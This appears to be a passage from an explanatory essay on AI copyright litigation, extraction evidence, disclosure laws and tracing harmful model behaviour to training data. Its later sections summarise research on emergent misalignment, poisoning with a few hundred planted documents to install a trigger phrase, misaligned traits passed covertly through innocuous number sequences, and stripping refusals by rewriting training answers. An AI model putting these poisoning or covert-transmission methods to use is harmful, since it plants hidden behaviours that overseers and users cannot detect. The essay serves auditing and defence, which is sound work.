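| Does the model contain a copy? | Whether the work can be recovered from the model |
| Does the output infringe? | Resemblance, with enough evidence of dependence to rule out coincidence |
| How much of the profit does the owner get? | Share |
| Does the user own copyright in the output? | What the user wrote or controlled |

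Courts accept rough shares even when dividing profits. In *Sheldon v. MGM* (1940), a film studio had copied a play, and experts attributed 5 to 12 per cent of the film's profits to the play. The US Supreme Court upheld an award of 20 per cent because the lower court had resolved the uncertainty against the infringer. Other payments don't depend on a share. *The Law and Economics of Generative AI and Copyright* (Cooper, Martens and colleagues, 2025) calls Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement over pirated books the largest copyright recovery of all time. It works out at about $3,000 per book, regardless of what the model learned from each one.

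### Copies inside a model

GEMA, the German music rights society, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs and won in the Munich Regional Court in November 2025. The judgment, LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), relies on a simple test in which GEMA's lawyers asked GPT-4 and GPT-4o for the words of each song, with web search off, and compared the answers with the originals. OpenAI didn't dispute that it had trained on the lyrics. The court found the lyrics too long and complex for the resemblance to be a coincidence.

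OpenAI argued that the lawyers had provoked the answers. To show how a user can do this, it gave the chatbot a riddle with 13 parts, such as "6 times 6" and another word for "without breath". Together, the answers formed lines from two of the songs. This showed that a prompt can supply the text, but the court pointed out that GEMA had only asked for the lyrics by title.

The court then held that the model itself contained copies. It compared the parameters to an MP3 file, which discards part of the sound, and to a type of JPEG that spreads a picture's information through the file. GEMA didn't have to identify which parameters held a song or explain how memorization works. The court also held OpenAI responsible for the outputs, because users who type such simple prompts don't control the result.

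In July 2026, the same court ruled against the music generator Suno over six songs. GEMA's staff had entered each song's original lyrics, title and genre, so the words in the output proved nothing, and the court compared only the music. LG München I (2026) reasoned that lyrics affect which syllables are stressed but don't determine melody, rhythm or harmony. It also cited a study in which nonsense words that sounded like a song's lyrics led Suno to generate music very close to the original.

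GEMA had entered 338 prompts, 176 of them for "Atemlos durch die Nacht", and submitted the most striking output for each song. The court correctly answered that repeating a prompt doesn't steer the model, because every run draws from the same probabilities. But choosing the best of many results makes a coincidental match more likely. Suno generates two recordings per prompt, so it made 352 for "Atemlos". If each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of sounding as similar to the song as the submitted one by coincidence, the chance of at least one such match would be 30 per cent. For "Mambo No. 5", with four prompts and eight recordings, it would be less than 1 per cent.

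Coincidence is still unlikely to explain a close match to a whole song, and Suno didn't argue that it did. But GEMA could have removed the doubt by entering the lyrics of songs released after training the same number of times and selecting the best matches in the same way. The court considered one output per song sufficient and refused Suno's request for a court-appointed expert, partly because Suno had given no other plausible explanation for the outputs.

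A week before the OpenAI judgment, the High Court in London reached a different result in *Getty Images v Stability AI*. According to Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)*, Getty, a picture agency, had dropped its claims about training and outputs after accepting that there was no evidence of training in the UK. That left the claim that Stability AI's image generator, Stable Diffusion, was an "infringing copy" that the company had brought into the country. Engadget's *UK High Court sides with Stability AI over Getty in copyright case* reports that the judge rejected this claim because the model does not store or reproduce the photographs.

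Both courts could be right about the facts, because a model can memorize song lyrics that appear on hundreds of websites much more easily than one photograph among billions. The legal disagreement may also be narrower than it looks, because the London judge was not considering a model from which someone had extracted the disputed works.

The appeals could change both results. Getty argues that an "infringing copy" need not involve an actual copy, Tobitt (2025) reports for Press Gazette. In *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*, the High Court judge gives Getty permission to appeal and calls the issue "a pure question of law", so better extraction evidence wouldn't settle it. OpenAI appealed in December 2025, according to the Swiss law firm MME (2026). The music site laut.de reported in *KI-Urteil* (2026) that OpenAI's appeal was still open when GEMA won against Suno, and that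 the Suno judgment wasn't final either.

The Court of Justice of the European Union is considering retrieved documents in a separate case, *Like Company v Google*, and has not yet ruled. The Advocate General, who advises the court, concluded in 2026 that a chatbot may infringe publishers' rights when it retrieves and reuses their articles, according to Digital Policy Alert. A log of the retrieved articles could directly prove that a publisher's article was in the model's input. Hong reports for Courthouse News that Google's lawyer said at the hearing there was no evidence that the model had reproduced specific articles, but accepted that memorization can't be completely ruled out.

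### The American rulings

In June 2025, two federal judges in California found that training on books was fair use, the American exception that permits some copying without a licence. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup assumed, as the authors claimed, that the models retained compressed copies of their books, and still found the training lawful. The authors had not alleged that Claude gave its users infringing copies. So proof of memorization, which was decisive in Munich, would have made little difference here.

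Extraction evidence was more important in *Kadrey v. Meta*. The plaintiffs' expert tried to make Meta's Llama models reproduce their books and got no more than 50 words from any of them, so Judge Vince Chhabria concluded that the models couldn't output enough of the text to matter. The tests with control books later found that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized nearly a third of *We Were Eight Years in Power*, by Ta-Nehisi Coates, one of the plaintiffs, though most of the memorized passages were too unlikely to be output in practice. The expert's result is a fair measure of what a reader could get from a model, but it is a poor guide to how much text the model's parameters store.

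Judge Chhabria found for Meta because, as Cooper, Martens and colleagues quote him, "these plaintiffs made the wrong arguments". He suggested that other authors could win by showing that AI-generated books take sales from human ones. An author could prove this harm with sales data, without extracting anything from the model.

These rulings have not settled the law. A federal appeals court ruled in September 2026 that the legal search company ROSS Intelligence had no fair use defence for training on a competitor's case summaries. But the court distinguished ROSS's tool from generative AI, according to The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026).

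### What an expert witness could claim

US federal judges must check that expert evidence is reliable before a jury hears it. Under *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), they consider, among other things, whether anyone has tested the method and what its known error rate is. Extraction can meet this standard if the expert uses controls.

Suppose an expert finds that a model outputs 60 consecutive words of Lind's lyrics when given only the title. The expert repeats the test, with the same number of tries, on 300 comparable songs released after training, and none produces a match that long. The false-positive rate is then below about 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, because a higher rate would probably have produced at least one match in 300 songs. The expert could responsibly say that the model very probably trained on Lind's words or a copy of them, but could not say which copy or how much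 her work contributed to the rest of the song.

The Munich court suggests another test for cases where the training data is unknown. An expert can measure the probability the model assigns to each word, which is high for memorized text. But it is also high for predictable text, so this test needs controls too.

An influence score would be much harder to defend. In the retraining tests on the larger language models, the rank correlation was around 0.4, which means that more than a third of pairs were in the wrong order. An expert who testified that "Salt Road" influenced a song more than Bell's track did would have to disclose an error rate of that size, and the other side could present a different published method with the opposite result.

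Influence evidence would be strongest for a small fine-tuned model whose developer had kept the complete training record. An expert could use the record to estimate how a publisher's catalogue affected the model's output, retrain the model without the catalogue to check the estimate, and report the difference with its margin of error. That would be good evidence of the whole catalogue's effect on the output, but it would not show what share of the output came from the catalogue.

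The expert must also test the right model. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4 from its German chatbot in April 2025, five months before the Munich hearing, so by then nobody could repeat GEMA's GPT-4 tests in the chatbot. A careful expert would record the date, the model version, the settings and every output, including the failures. GEMA's record was open to dispute because some of its tests used a custom assistant whose instructions described it as an expert that knows all song lyrics.

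The developer holds most of the evidence. A court can order the developer to preserve the parameters, the training data and the records of the training run, and can limit who sees them. The Munich court issued two secrecy orders in the OpenAI case.

After a developer loses a case like this, its model can also pass an extraction test even if nothing has been removed from its parameters. The Munich court recognised that developers can't easily remove training data from a model but still required OpenAI to prevent further infringements. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* lists output filters among the possible measures. A filter would block the lyrics from the output but leave them in the parameters, and the court had prohibited copies there too.

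### Authorship and control

The person who writes a prompt may want copyright in the result. In January 2025, the U.S. Copyright Office distinguished AI that assists a human author from AI output whose expression nobody sufficiently controlled. It concluded that prompts alone don't currently provide enough control. In 2023, the Office had refused to register a picture that Jason Allen made by entering at least 624 prompts into the image generator Midjourney unless he disclaimed the generated parts.

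US law also considers each element of a work separately. A user who types their own poem into a music generator keeps the copyright in the poem, even if it is a small part of the song, but may have none in the melody. Drafts and revision histories would show which elements the user wrote, but a score for human contribution, such as the information measure that Xie and colleagues proposed, would combine the poem and the melody into one number.

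Other countries set different thresholds. In 2023, two courts ruled on AI-generated images without calculating what percentage of the image came from the person. Cooper, Martens and colleagues describe one of the cases, *Li v Liu*, in which the Beijing Internet Court granted copyright to a person who had refined an image through extensive prompts and settings. In the other, a Czech court refused protection for an image made with DALL-E because the AI had created it.

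The best-known American case doesn't determine how much human control makes someone an author, because Stephen Thaler had named his machine as the only author of a picture. The courts held that an author must be human. The Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal, as the website Tech Jacks Solutions notes. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Generated Music Poses Legal Quandaries Around Transparency* (2026) describes the point at which human input becomes authorship as an open question.

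### What disclosure laws reveal

In both Munich cases, GEMA could rely on a simple comparison because the companies didn't dispute that they had trained on the songs. Most rightsholders don't know whether a developer used their work, and several laws now require some disclosure.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content, using an official template. The duty began in August 2025 for new models, and older ones have until August 2027. The amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems but not this duty. Developers must name large public datasets and the top 10 per cent of scraped web domains by amount of content, though small companies can list fewer domains. The summary might therefore include a newspaper's website but probably not a songwriter's small one.

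Since August 2026, Article 50 of the Act has required providers of new generative systems to label outputs in a form that software can detect. The amendment gave providers of systems already on the market a few more months. California's AI Transparency Act has a similar requirement for images, video and sound, and also requires large providers to offer a free detection tool. A separate California law, in effect since January 2026, requires developers to publish a general description of their training datasets, including whether they contain copyrighted material.

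A bill in the US Congress, the TRAIN Act, would let a copyright owner demand to know whether a developer had used a particular work. If the developer ignored the demand, a court would presume that it had copied the work unless the developer proved otherwise. The bill was introduced in January 2026 and will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

| Rule | What an outsider learns | What the outsider could then test |
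|---|---|---|
| EU training summary | Main datasets and web domains | Whether a named public dataset contains the work |
| California dataset law | A general description of the data | Usually nothing about a particular work |
| EU and California labelling rules | Whether a file carries a provider's mark | Which provider's system probably made it |
| TRAIN Act (proposed) | Whether the developer used a named work | Whether outputs reproduce that work |

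None of these rules gives outsiders the model's parameters, the full training data or a record of the training run, so they could not use the disclosures to calculate an influence function, unroll the training or retrain the model.

The law firm AGG argues in *Knowing Is (Only) Half the Battle* that the TRAIN Act would be weak, because proof of training shows only access to a work, not infringement. But reliable confirmation that a developer trained on a work would be more useful than AGG suggests. It would establish a fact that outsiders find hard to prove, especially for a single work, and put an American songwriter in much the same position as GEMA. The Act's greater weakness is that outsiders have little means of checking a false denial, since failing to extract a work from a model doesn't show that the developer left it out of the training data.

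### When nobody can separate the causes

Tort law, which deals with compensation for harm, sometimes divides responsibility without proof of who caused what. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), a woman had developed a tumour after her mother took DES, a drug that many companies sold in identical form, and she couldn't identify the manufacturer. The Supreme Court of California held that each company she had sued could be liable in proportion to its market share, unless it proved that it hadn't made the pills her mother took.

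In *Sindell*, a company's market share stands for the probability that it made the pills, so over many cases each company pays for roughly the harm it caused. A court could similarly order that authors be paid according to their share of the training data, but many recordings shaped "Grey Ferry" together, so better records wouldn't reveal a single source. The recordings also differ in ways that the pills didn't, so a share based on length would pay more for an hour of dull accompaniment than for a memorable chorus.

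The roles are also reversed. *Sindell* lets an innocent victim recover damages when several wrongdoers can't be told apart, but it offers no rule for dividing one developer's payment among thousands of innocent musicians. The analogy would work better if Lind found a song that infringed her lyrics and any of four companies' models could have generated it. Only one of the companies' models would have generated the song, and each company's market share could stand for the probability that it was responsible.

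Courts have also dealt with causes that are each enough on their own. If two people carelessly start fires that merge and burn down a house, and either fire alone would have destroyed it, many courts hold both people responsible. The leave-one-out effect of each fire is zero, as it can be for either of two identical works. By the same reasoning, a developer could be liable for using a work even if its leave-one-out effect were zero. But the claimant would have to show that her work was enough on its own, which Lind might be unable to do for one of 201 recordings. The rule also doesn't divide responsibility into shares, because each person who started a fire can be liable for the whole house.

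## Tracing harmful behaviour to training data

Suppose a company fine-tunes a chatbot on career advice, and the chatbot begins to give dangerous answers to medical questions. An engineer or outside auditor needs to find the training examples that may have caused the change, confirm that they did, and remove them. This doesn't require dividing the blame among the people who wrote the examples.

Tracing harmful behaviour to training data is easier than setting a royalty, because errors do less damage. If a method scores "Salt Road" too low, Marta Lind loses money. If it wrongly picks 500 harmless examples out of 60,000 for deletion, deleting them barely affects the chatbot. How the method ranks the deleted examples doesn't matter, and retraining can show whether the deletion worked. A method too unreliable for setting payments can therefore still be useful here if it finds enough of the examples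 that cause the harmful behaviour.

### Scoring examples by a trait

An ordinary influence function explains the probability of one particular text, but an overseer usually cares about a trait such as malice, which can appear in countless different sentences. *Concept Influence* therefore changes the target. While a model processes a text x, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, called activations. Researchers can train a simple classifier to recognize malice from these numbers, and its weights give a direction v. The number that stands for the output is then

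f(θ) = v · a(x; θ)

where a is the list of activations. It measures how strongly the trait shows up inside the model, and the rest of the influence formula stays the same.

The researchers tested this on four fine-tuning datasets, each half harmless and half bad. The bad halves contained extreme opinions, dangerous medical advice, insecure code and wrong answers to school mathematics problems. Training on narrow data like this can make a model misbehave on unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. The researchers fine-tuned two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, removed the highest-scoring examples, retrained, and had another model rate the answers for malice on a scale from 0 to 100.

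For malice in the first model, the new score beat ordinary influence functions on all four datasets and found more relevant training examples. For instance, one answer recommended violent revenge and mentioned identity checks and free speech law in passing. Ordinary influence functions traced it to examples about legal terms, tax relief and food, while the new score traced it to examples about oppression, conspiracy theories and crime.

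A much simpler method, Vector Filter, calculates v · a for each training text without using gradients. It scored 1,000 examples in 57 seconds, compared with 1,170 seconds for Concept Influence. But it measures whether a text displays the trait rather than what the text taught the model, so it sometimes failed completely on the incorrect mathematics answers, which don't look malicious.

Vector Filter did best on a real collection of conversations written by volunteers. Fine-tuning on the whole collection raised a model's score for following instructions from 38 to 67 and its malice score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Fine-tuning on only the 5 per cent of examples that looked safest also raised the instruction score to 67, but the malice score was 0.8. These malice scores are all very low, and training on less data could account for some of the difference.

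### When deletion works

Deleting half of a dataset that is half bad is a favourable test. Rosser and Lee (2026), in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, compared an easy case with a realistic one. In the easy case, they mixed 6,000 examples of reckless financial advice with 6,000 harmless ones, deleted the 6,000 that each method ranked highest, and retrained:

| Method for choosing 6,000 examples | Bad examples found | Misaligned answers after retraining |
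|---|---|---|
| No deletion | – | 18.7% |
| Random choice | 50.3% | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC influence functions | 70.8% | 12.2% |
| Change in activations during fine-tuning | 67.6% | 6.1% |
| Classifier on activations | 76.4% | 2.7% |
| Another language model reading each example | 97.3% | 0.0% |

Influence functions barely beat random choice here. The third method found slightly fewer bad examples but reduced misalignment far more, so which examples a method finds matters as well as how many.

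The realistic case used about 25,000 examples from the data that turned OLMo 3 7B into a chatbot. Rosser and Lee looked at seven behaviours, such as presenting both sides of every question, leaning liberal and telling upset users that their feelings are valid. For each behaviour, they deleted the 10 or 25 per cent of examples that each method ranked highest. For most behaviours, no method did reliably better than random deletion. Fewer than 0.2 per cent of the examples contained wording like "your feelings are valid", yet the model kept using it after they deleted 10 per cent of the examples.

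A model fine-tuned only on coding problems also picked up most of these behaviours. The researchers' best guess is that earlier training had already taught the model to act like a typical assistant, and that almost any fine-tuning brings this out. If so, no particular group of fine-tuning examples causes these behaviours. The exception was refusing harmful requests. Deleting the top-ranked examples reduced refusals, and adding such examples to the coding-only data brought them back. The researchers trained small matrices added to the model on a 1 per cent sample of the fine-tuning data, so a full run may give different results.

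Even when all the training examples are bad, some contribute more to a model's misalignment than others. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 pieces of wrong career advice, and 45 per cent of its answers to other questions were then misaligned. Deleting a random fifth of the examples hardly changed this rate, but deleting the most influential fifth lowered it to about 40 per cent, and deleting the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55 per cent.

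But a random 5 per cent of the advice made the model about as misaligned as the full dataset did. Most of the examples are therefore interchangeable, like the 201 folk recordings, and deleting one would change almost nothing. To get a safe model, an engineer would have to delete the whole dataset, not only the highest-scoring examples.

Removing a whole subject from the pretraining data can have lasting effects. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* describes models pretrained on data filtered to remove dangerous biology. Even after fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of expert papers, these models had noticeably less knowledge of the subject than models trained without the filter.

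### Deleting, repeating and rewriting

Deletion might fail because the scores pick the wrong examples, or because removing the right ones does too little. To separate these explanations, Luo, Wang and colleagues (*From Reweighting to Rewriting*, 2026) changed the same examples in different ways. They studied abstention, declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer. They used EK-FAC to rank 64,000 fine-tuning examples and took 1,600 from each end of the ranking. They called examples "helpful" if they were predicted to strengthen abstention and "harmful" if they were predicted to weaken it.

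They then deleted the 1,600 examples, doubled their weight, or kept the questions and replaced the answers with either refusals or statements of willingness to comply. Every run used the same starting model and data order.

Deletion and double weight had weak and unstable effects, sometimes in the wrong direction, and didn't reliably beat the same changes to random examples. Rewriting worked much better. The table gives the percentage of unanswerable questions on which each model abstained after the researchers rewrote the answers to encourage abstention:

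| Model | Original data | 1,600 random examples rewritten | 1,600 "helpful" rewritten | 1,600 "harmful" rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35.4% | 38.5% | 43.0% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 47.5% | 47.6% | 56.1% | 63.2% |
| Gemma3-4B | 42.0% | 47.5% | 62.8% | 49.3% |
| OLMo2-7B | 46.9% | 50.2% | 59.7% | 63.3% |

The effects also changed during training. Rewriting "helpful" examples often caused a large early rise that slowly faded, while the effect of rewriting "harmful" ones tended to appear later and keep growing. Gemma was an exception, because rewriting the "helpful" group had the larger final effect. An auditor who tested only one checkpoint could therefore rank the two groups in the wrong order.

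The contrast was even sharper for safety. On HarmBench, a test of whether models refuse harmful requests, OLMo2-7B scored 0.841 with the original data. Deleting the examples that supposedly taught refusal gave 0.825, and deleting random ones gave 0.806. Rewriting the same examples to comply with harmful requests cut the score to 0.416, while rewriting random ones cut it to 0.631.

These results are a strong reason not to treat a high score as proof of responsibility. Suppose an annotator guessed the answer to a question about an unknown composer, and the example ranks among the most "harmful". If researchers replace the guess with "I don't know" and the model abstains more, they have measured the effect of the new answer. To show that the annotator's guess had taught the model to guess, they would have to delete the example and find that the model guessed less. In this study, deleting even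 1,600 such examples had no reliable effect. Engineers can use the score to choose which examples to replace, but it would be unfair to use it as evidence against the annotator.

### A few documents can be enough

A tiny part of the training data can still be the sole cause of a behaviour. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters on data that included documents planted to teach them to write gibberish after a certain phrase. At every model size, 100 planted documents were too few but about 250 were enough, even though the largest models trained on over 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training tokens, or about one token in 600,000.

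The models wrote normally without the phrase, and nothing else in the data would have taught them to react to it this way. The planted documents were therefore fully responsible for the behaviour, but their share would be close to zero if it were measured by the amount of text.

An overseer could stop the behaviour without finding every planted document. Removing 150 of the 250 would leave 100, which is probably too few to cause it. But if an attacker had planted 500, removing half would leave the behaviour intact, and removing any single document would show no effect. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and a subtler one might take a different number of documents.

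The harder problem is that nobody can trace an output they have never observed, and a hidden phrase may never come up in testing. *Concept Influence* includes a small experiment that compared a model's internal features before and after fine-tuning on planted examples, without using any knowledge of the phrase. Features that were new after fine-tuning picked out the planted examples with an average precision of about 0.95 out of 1. However, the model had only 33 million parameters and wrote children's stories.

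### Data that looks harmless

The data responsible for a behaviour may have no visible connection with it. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues reported that one model can pass on a trait to another through text that never mentions it. They instructed a "teacher" model to love owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and filtered out anything else. They then fine-tuned a "student", a copy of the original model, on the numbers. The student named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60 per cent of the time, up from 12 per cent, according to the later journal version, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2026).

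Harmful traits spread in the same way. A student trained on numbers from a misaligned teacher gave misaligned answers about 10 per cent of the time, roughly ten times as often as students of normal teachers, even though the researchers had removed 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Neither language models nor people who read the data could reliably detect the trait.

Researchers disagree about how often this happens in ordinary training. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that in open models the effect depends on the size of the small matrices that LoRA adds, and disappears when fine-tuning changes all the parameters. It also depends on the wording around the question. One student model mentioned wolves in 50.4 per cent of its answers when the prompt began with the same standing instruction as in fine-tuning, but only 19.9 per cent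 with a different instruction. These findings make the effect look less dangerous in practice, but they don't explain the most reliable results, which came from OpenAI's fine-tuning service, because OpenAI doesn't publish how that service works.

*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that training the student on the teacher's numbers can strengthen a different trait more than the teacher's own, so a test for the teacher's trait alone could miss the change.

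A word search would find no mention of owls in this data, and the language model that did so well on financial advice would probably flag none of the examples. A record of which model wrote the data would be more useful. Cloud and colleagues found that traits passed only between models with the same or closely matched starting parameters, so the record would also narrow the search to data from such models.

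### A procedure that can support an accusation

Taken together, these experiments suggest a procedure for testing whether certain data caused a harmful behaviour:

1. Define the behaviour, the test questions and the attribution method before calculating any scores, so that nobody can pick a convenient method afterwards.
2. Score the training examples, keeping some of the test questions aside for the final comparison.
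3. Examine the highest-scoring examples and form a hypothesis about a group, such as "the advice from this supplier" or "everything that this model generated".
4. Remove or rewrite the whole group, including members with low scores.
5. Retrain with the same settings and data order, and repeat with several seeds.
6. Do the same with random groups of equal size.
7. If possible, add the group to data that doesn't produce the behaviour, and check whether the behaviour appears.

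The third step matters because influence scores alone don't explain why some examples affect the model more than others. Paulo and colleagues found that overconfident and clearly wrong advice tended to have higher scores, but choosing examples by these qualities changed the model less than choosing them by influence. They don't know what makes the most influential examples so effective.

The random groups separate the effect of removing the suspected data from the effect of training on less data. In Rosser and Lee's easy case, random deletion cut misalignment from 18.7 to 13.9 per cent. Deletion guided by influence functions cut it to 12.2 per cent, which would have looked like a clear success without the random comparison.

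Comparisons also need repeated training runs. Paulo and colleagues judged 440 answers per model. At a misalignment rate of 40 to 45 per cent, sampling alone gives the difference between two models a standard error of about 3.3 percentage points, so a drop of 5 points could easily be chance. They trained 12 models for each comparison, which reduces the standard error to about 1 point if the answers are independent. Differences between seeds would increase both standard errors.

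A positive result shows that the group caused part of the behaviour under these training conditions. A negative result doesn't rule out the group as a cause if other data could have the same effect, so the next test should remove the group and that data together.

### Who can run the test

| Test | What it requires | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Read or search the data | The training data | The developer, or anyone for fully open models |
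| Calculate influence scores | The data and the parameters | The same |
| Repeat the fine-tuning | The fine-tuning data and its order, the starting checkpoint, the settings and a few powerful processors | The same |
| Repeat part of the pretraining | Checkpoints with the optimizer's running averages, and the data in its original order | The developer, or anyone for a few open models such as Pythia |
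| Repeat all of the pretraining | All the data and settings, and as much computation as the original run | In practice, only large developers |

Open models make some of these tests affordable. Pythia's developers published its code, checkpoints and optimizer states, so Souly and colleagues could resume training a 6.9-billion-parameter model from the halfway point and add planted text. Luo and colleagues ran their fine-tuning experiments on eight data-centre GPUs. Rosser and Lee spent more time and money on retraining than on all their scoring.

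For most commercial models, an outsider has none of this, and the training summaries that disclosure laws require don't provide it. Scores from a public model are a poor substitute. When Paulo and colleagues compared the influence rankings of different models, the correlations were mostly between 0.3 and 0.6 on one dataset and sometimes negative on two others. The correlations between runs of the same model with different seeds were 0.75 to 0.85. Luo and colleagues had more success using rankings from OLMo2-1B to choose which examples to rewrite for three other models, which generally worked better than choosing at random. Investigators could therefore use a public model to decide where to look, but they have to run the test on the model under investigation.

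A regulator could have the developer run the experiment on its own machines while an auditor chooses the groups and keeps the test questions secret. The auditor would also need the complete training configuration. According to *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, attribution scores can be wrong if the formula doesn't match the make-up of the batches, the order of the data or the learning-rate schedule. Discarding these records after training makes a later investigation much harder, so requiring developers to keep them might help auditors more than a better attribution method would.

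### When the cause is spread over millions of examples

Sometimes the smallest group that the test can link to the behaviour will be most of the dataset. Suppose a music model writes contemptuous lyrics about women because a large part of the million songs it was trained on contain such lyrics. Removing any one songwriter's work would have no measurable effect, and many of the songwriters never knew that a developer would train on their songs.

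The developer's decisions, in contrast, have a large counterfactual effect. The developer chose the collection, decided whether to filter it, set the training objective, tested the model and released it. A different choice at any of these stages could have prevented the lyrics or kept them from the public. The developer can also find the fault by testing the model's outputs, without tracing the fault to any song. The developer should therefore bear primary responsibility, even if nobody can identify the examples that caused the behaviour.

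People other than the developer can share responsibility for a model's harmful behaviour. Someone who deliberately plants documents is responsible for what the model learns from them, and so is a supplier who knowingly sells bad data as good. A company that fine-tunes another developer's safe model on reckless advice is responsible for the resulting change. But an annotator who followed the developer's instructions is not responsible in the same way, even if their examples have the highest attribution scores.

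A developer that properly tested its finished model could reasonably argue, the first time such a failure occurs, that it couldn't have detected a trait hidden in number sequences. That defence is weaker if the developer trained on another model's output without recording which model produced it, or kept its own model in service after the harmful answers were discovered.
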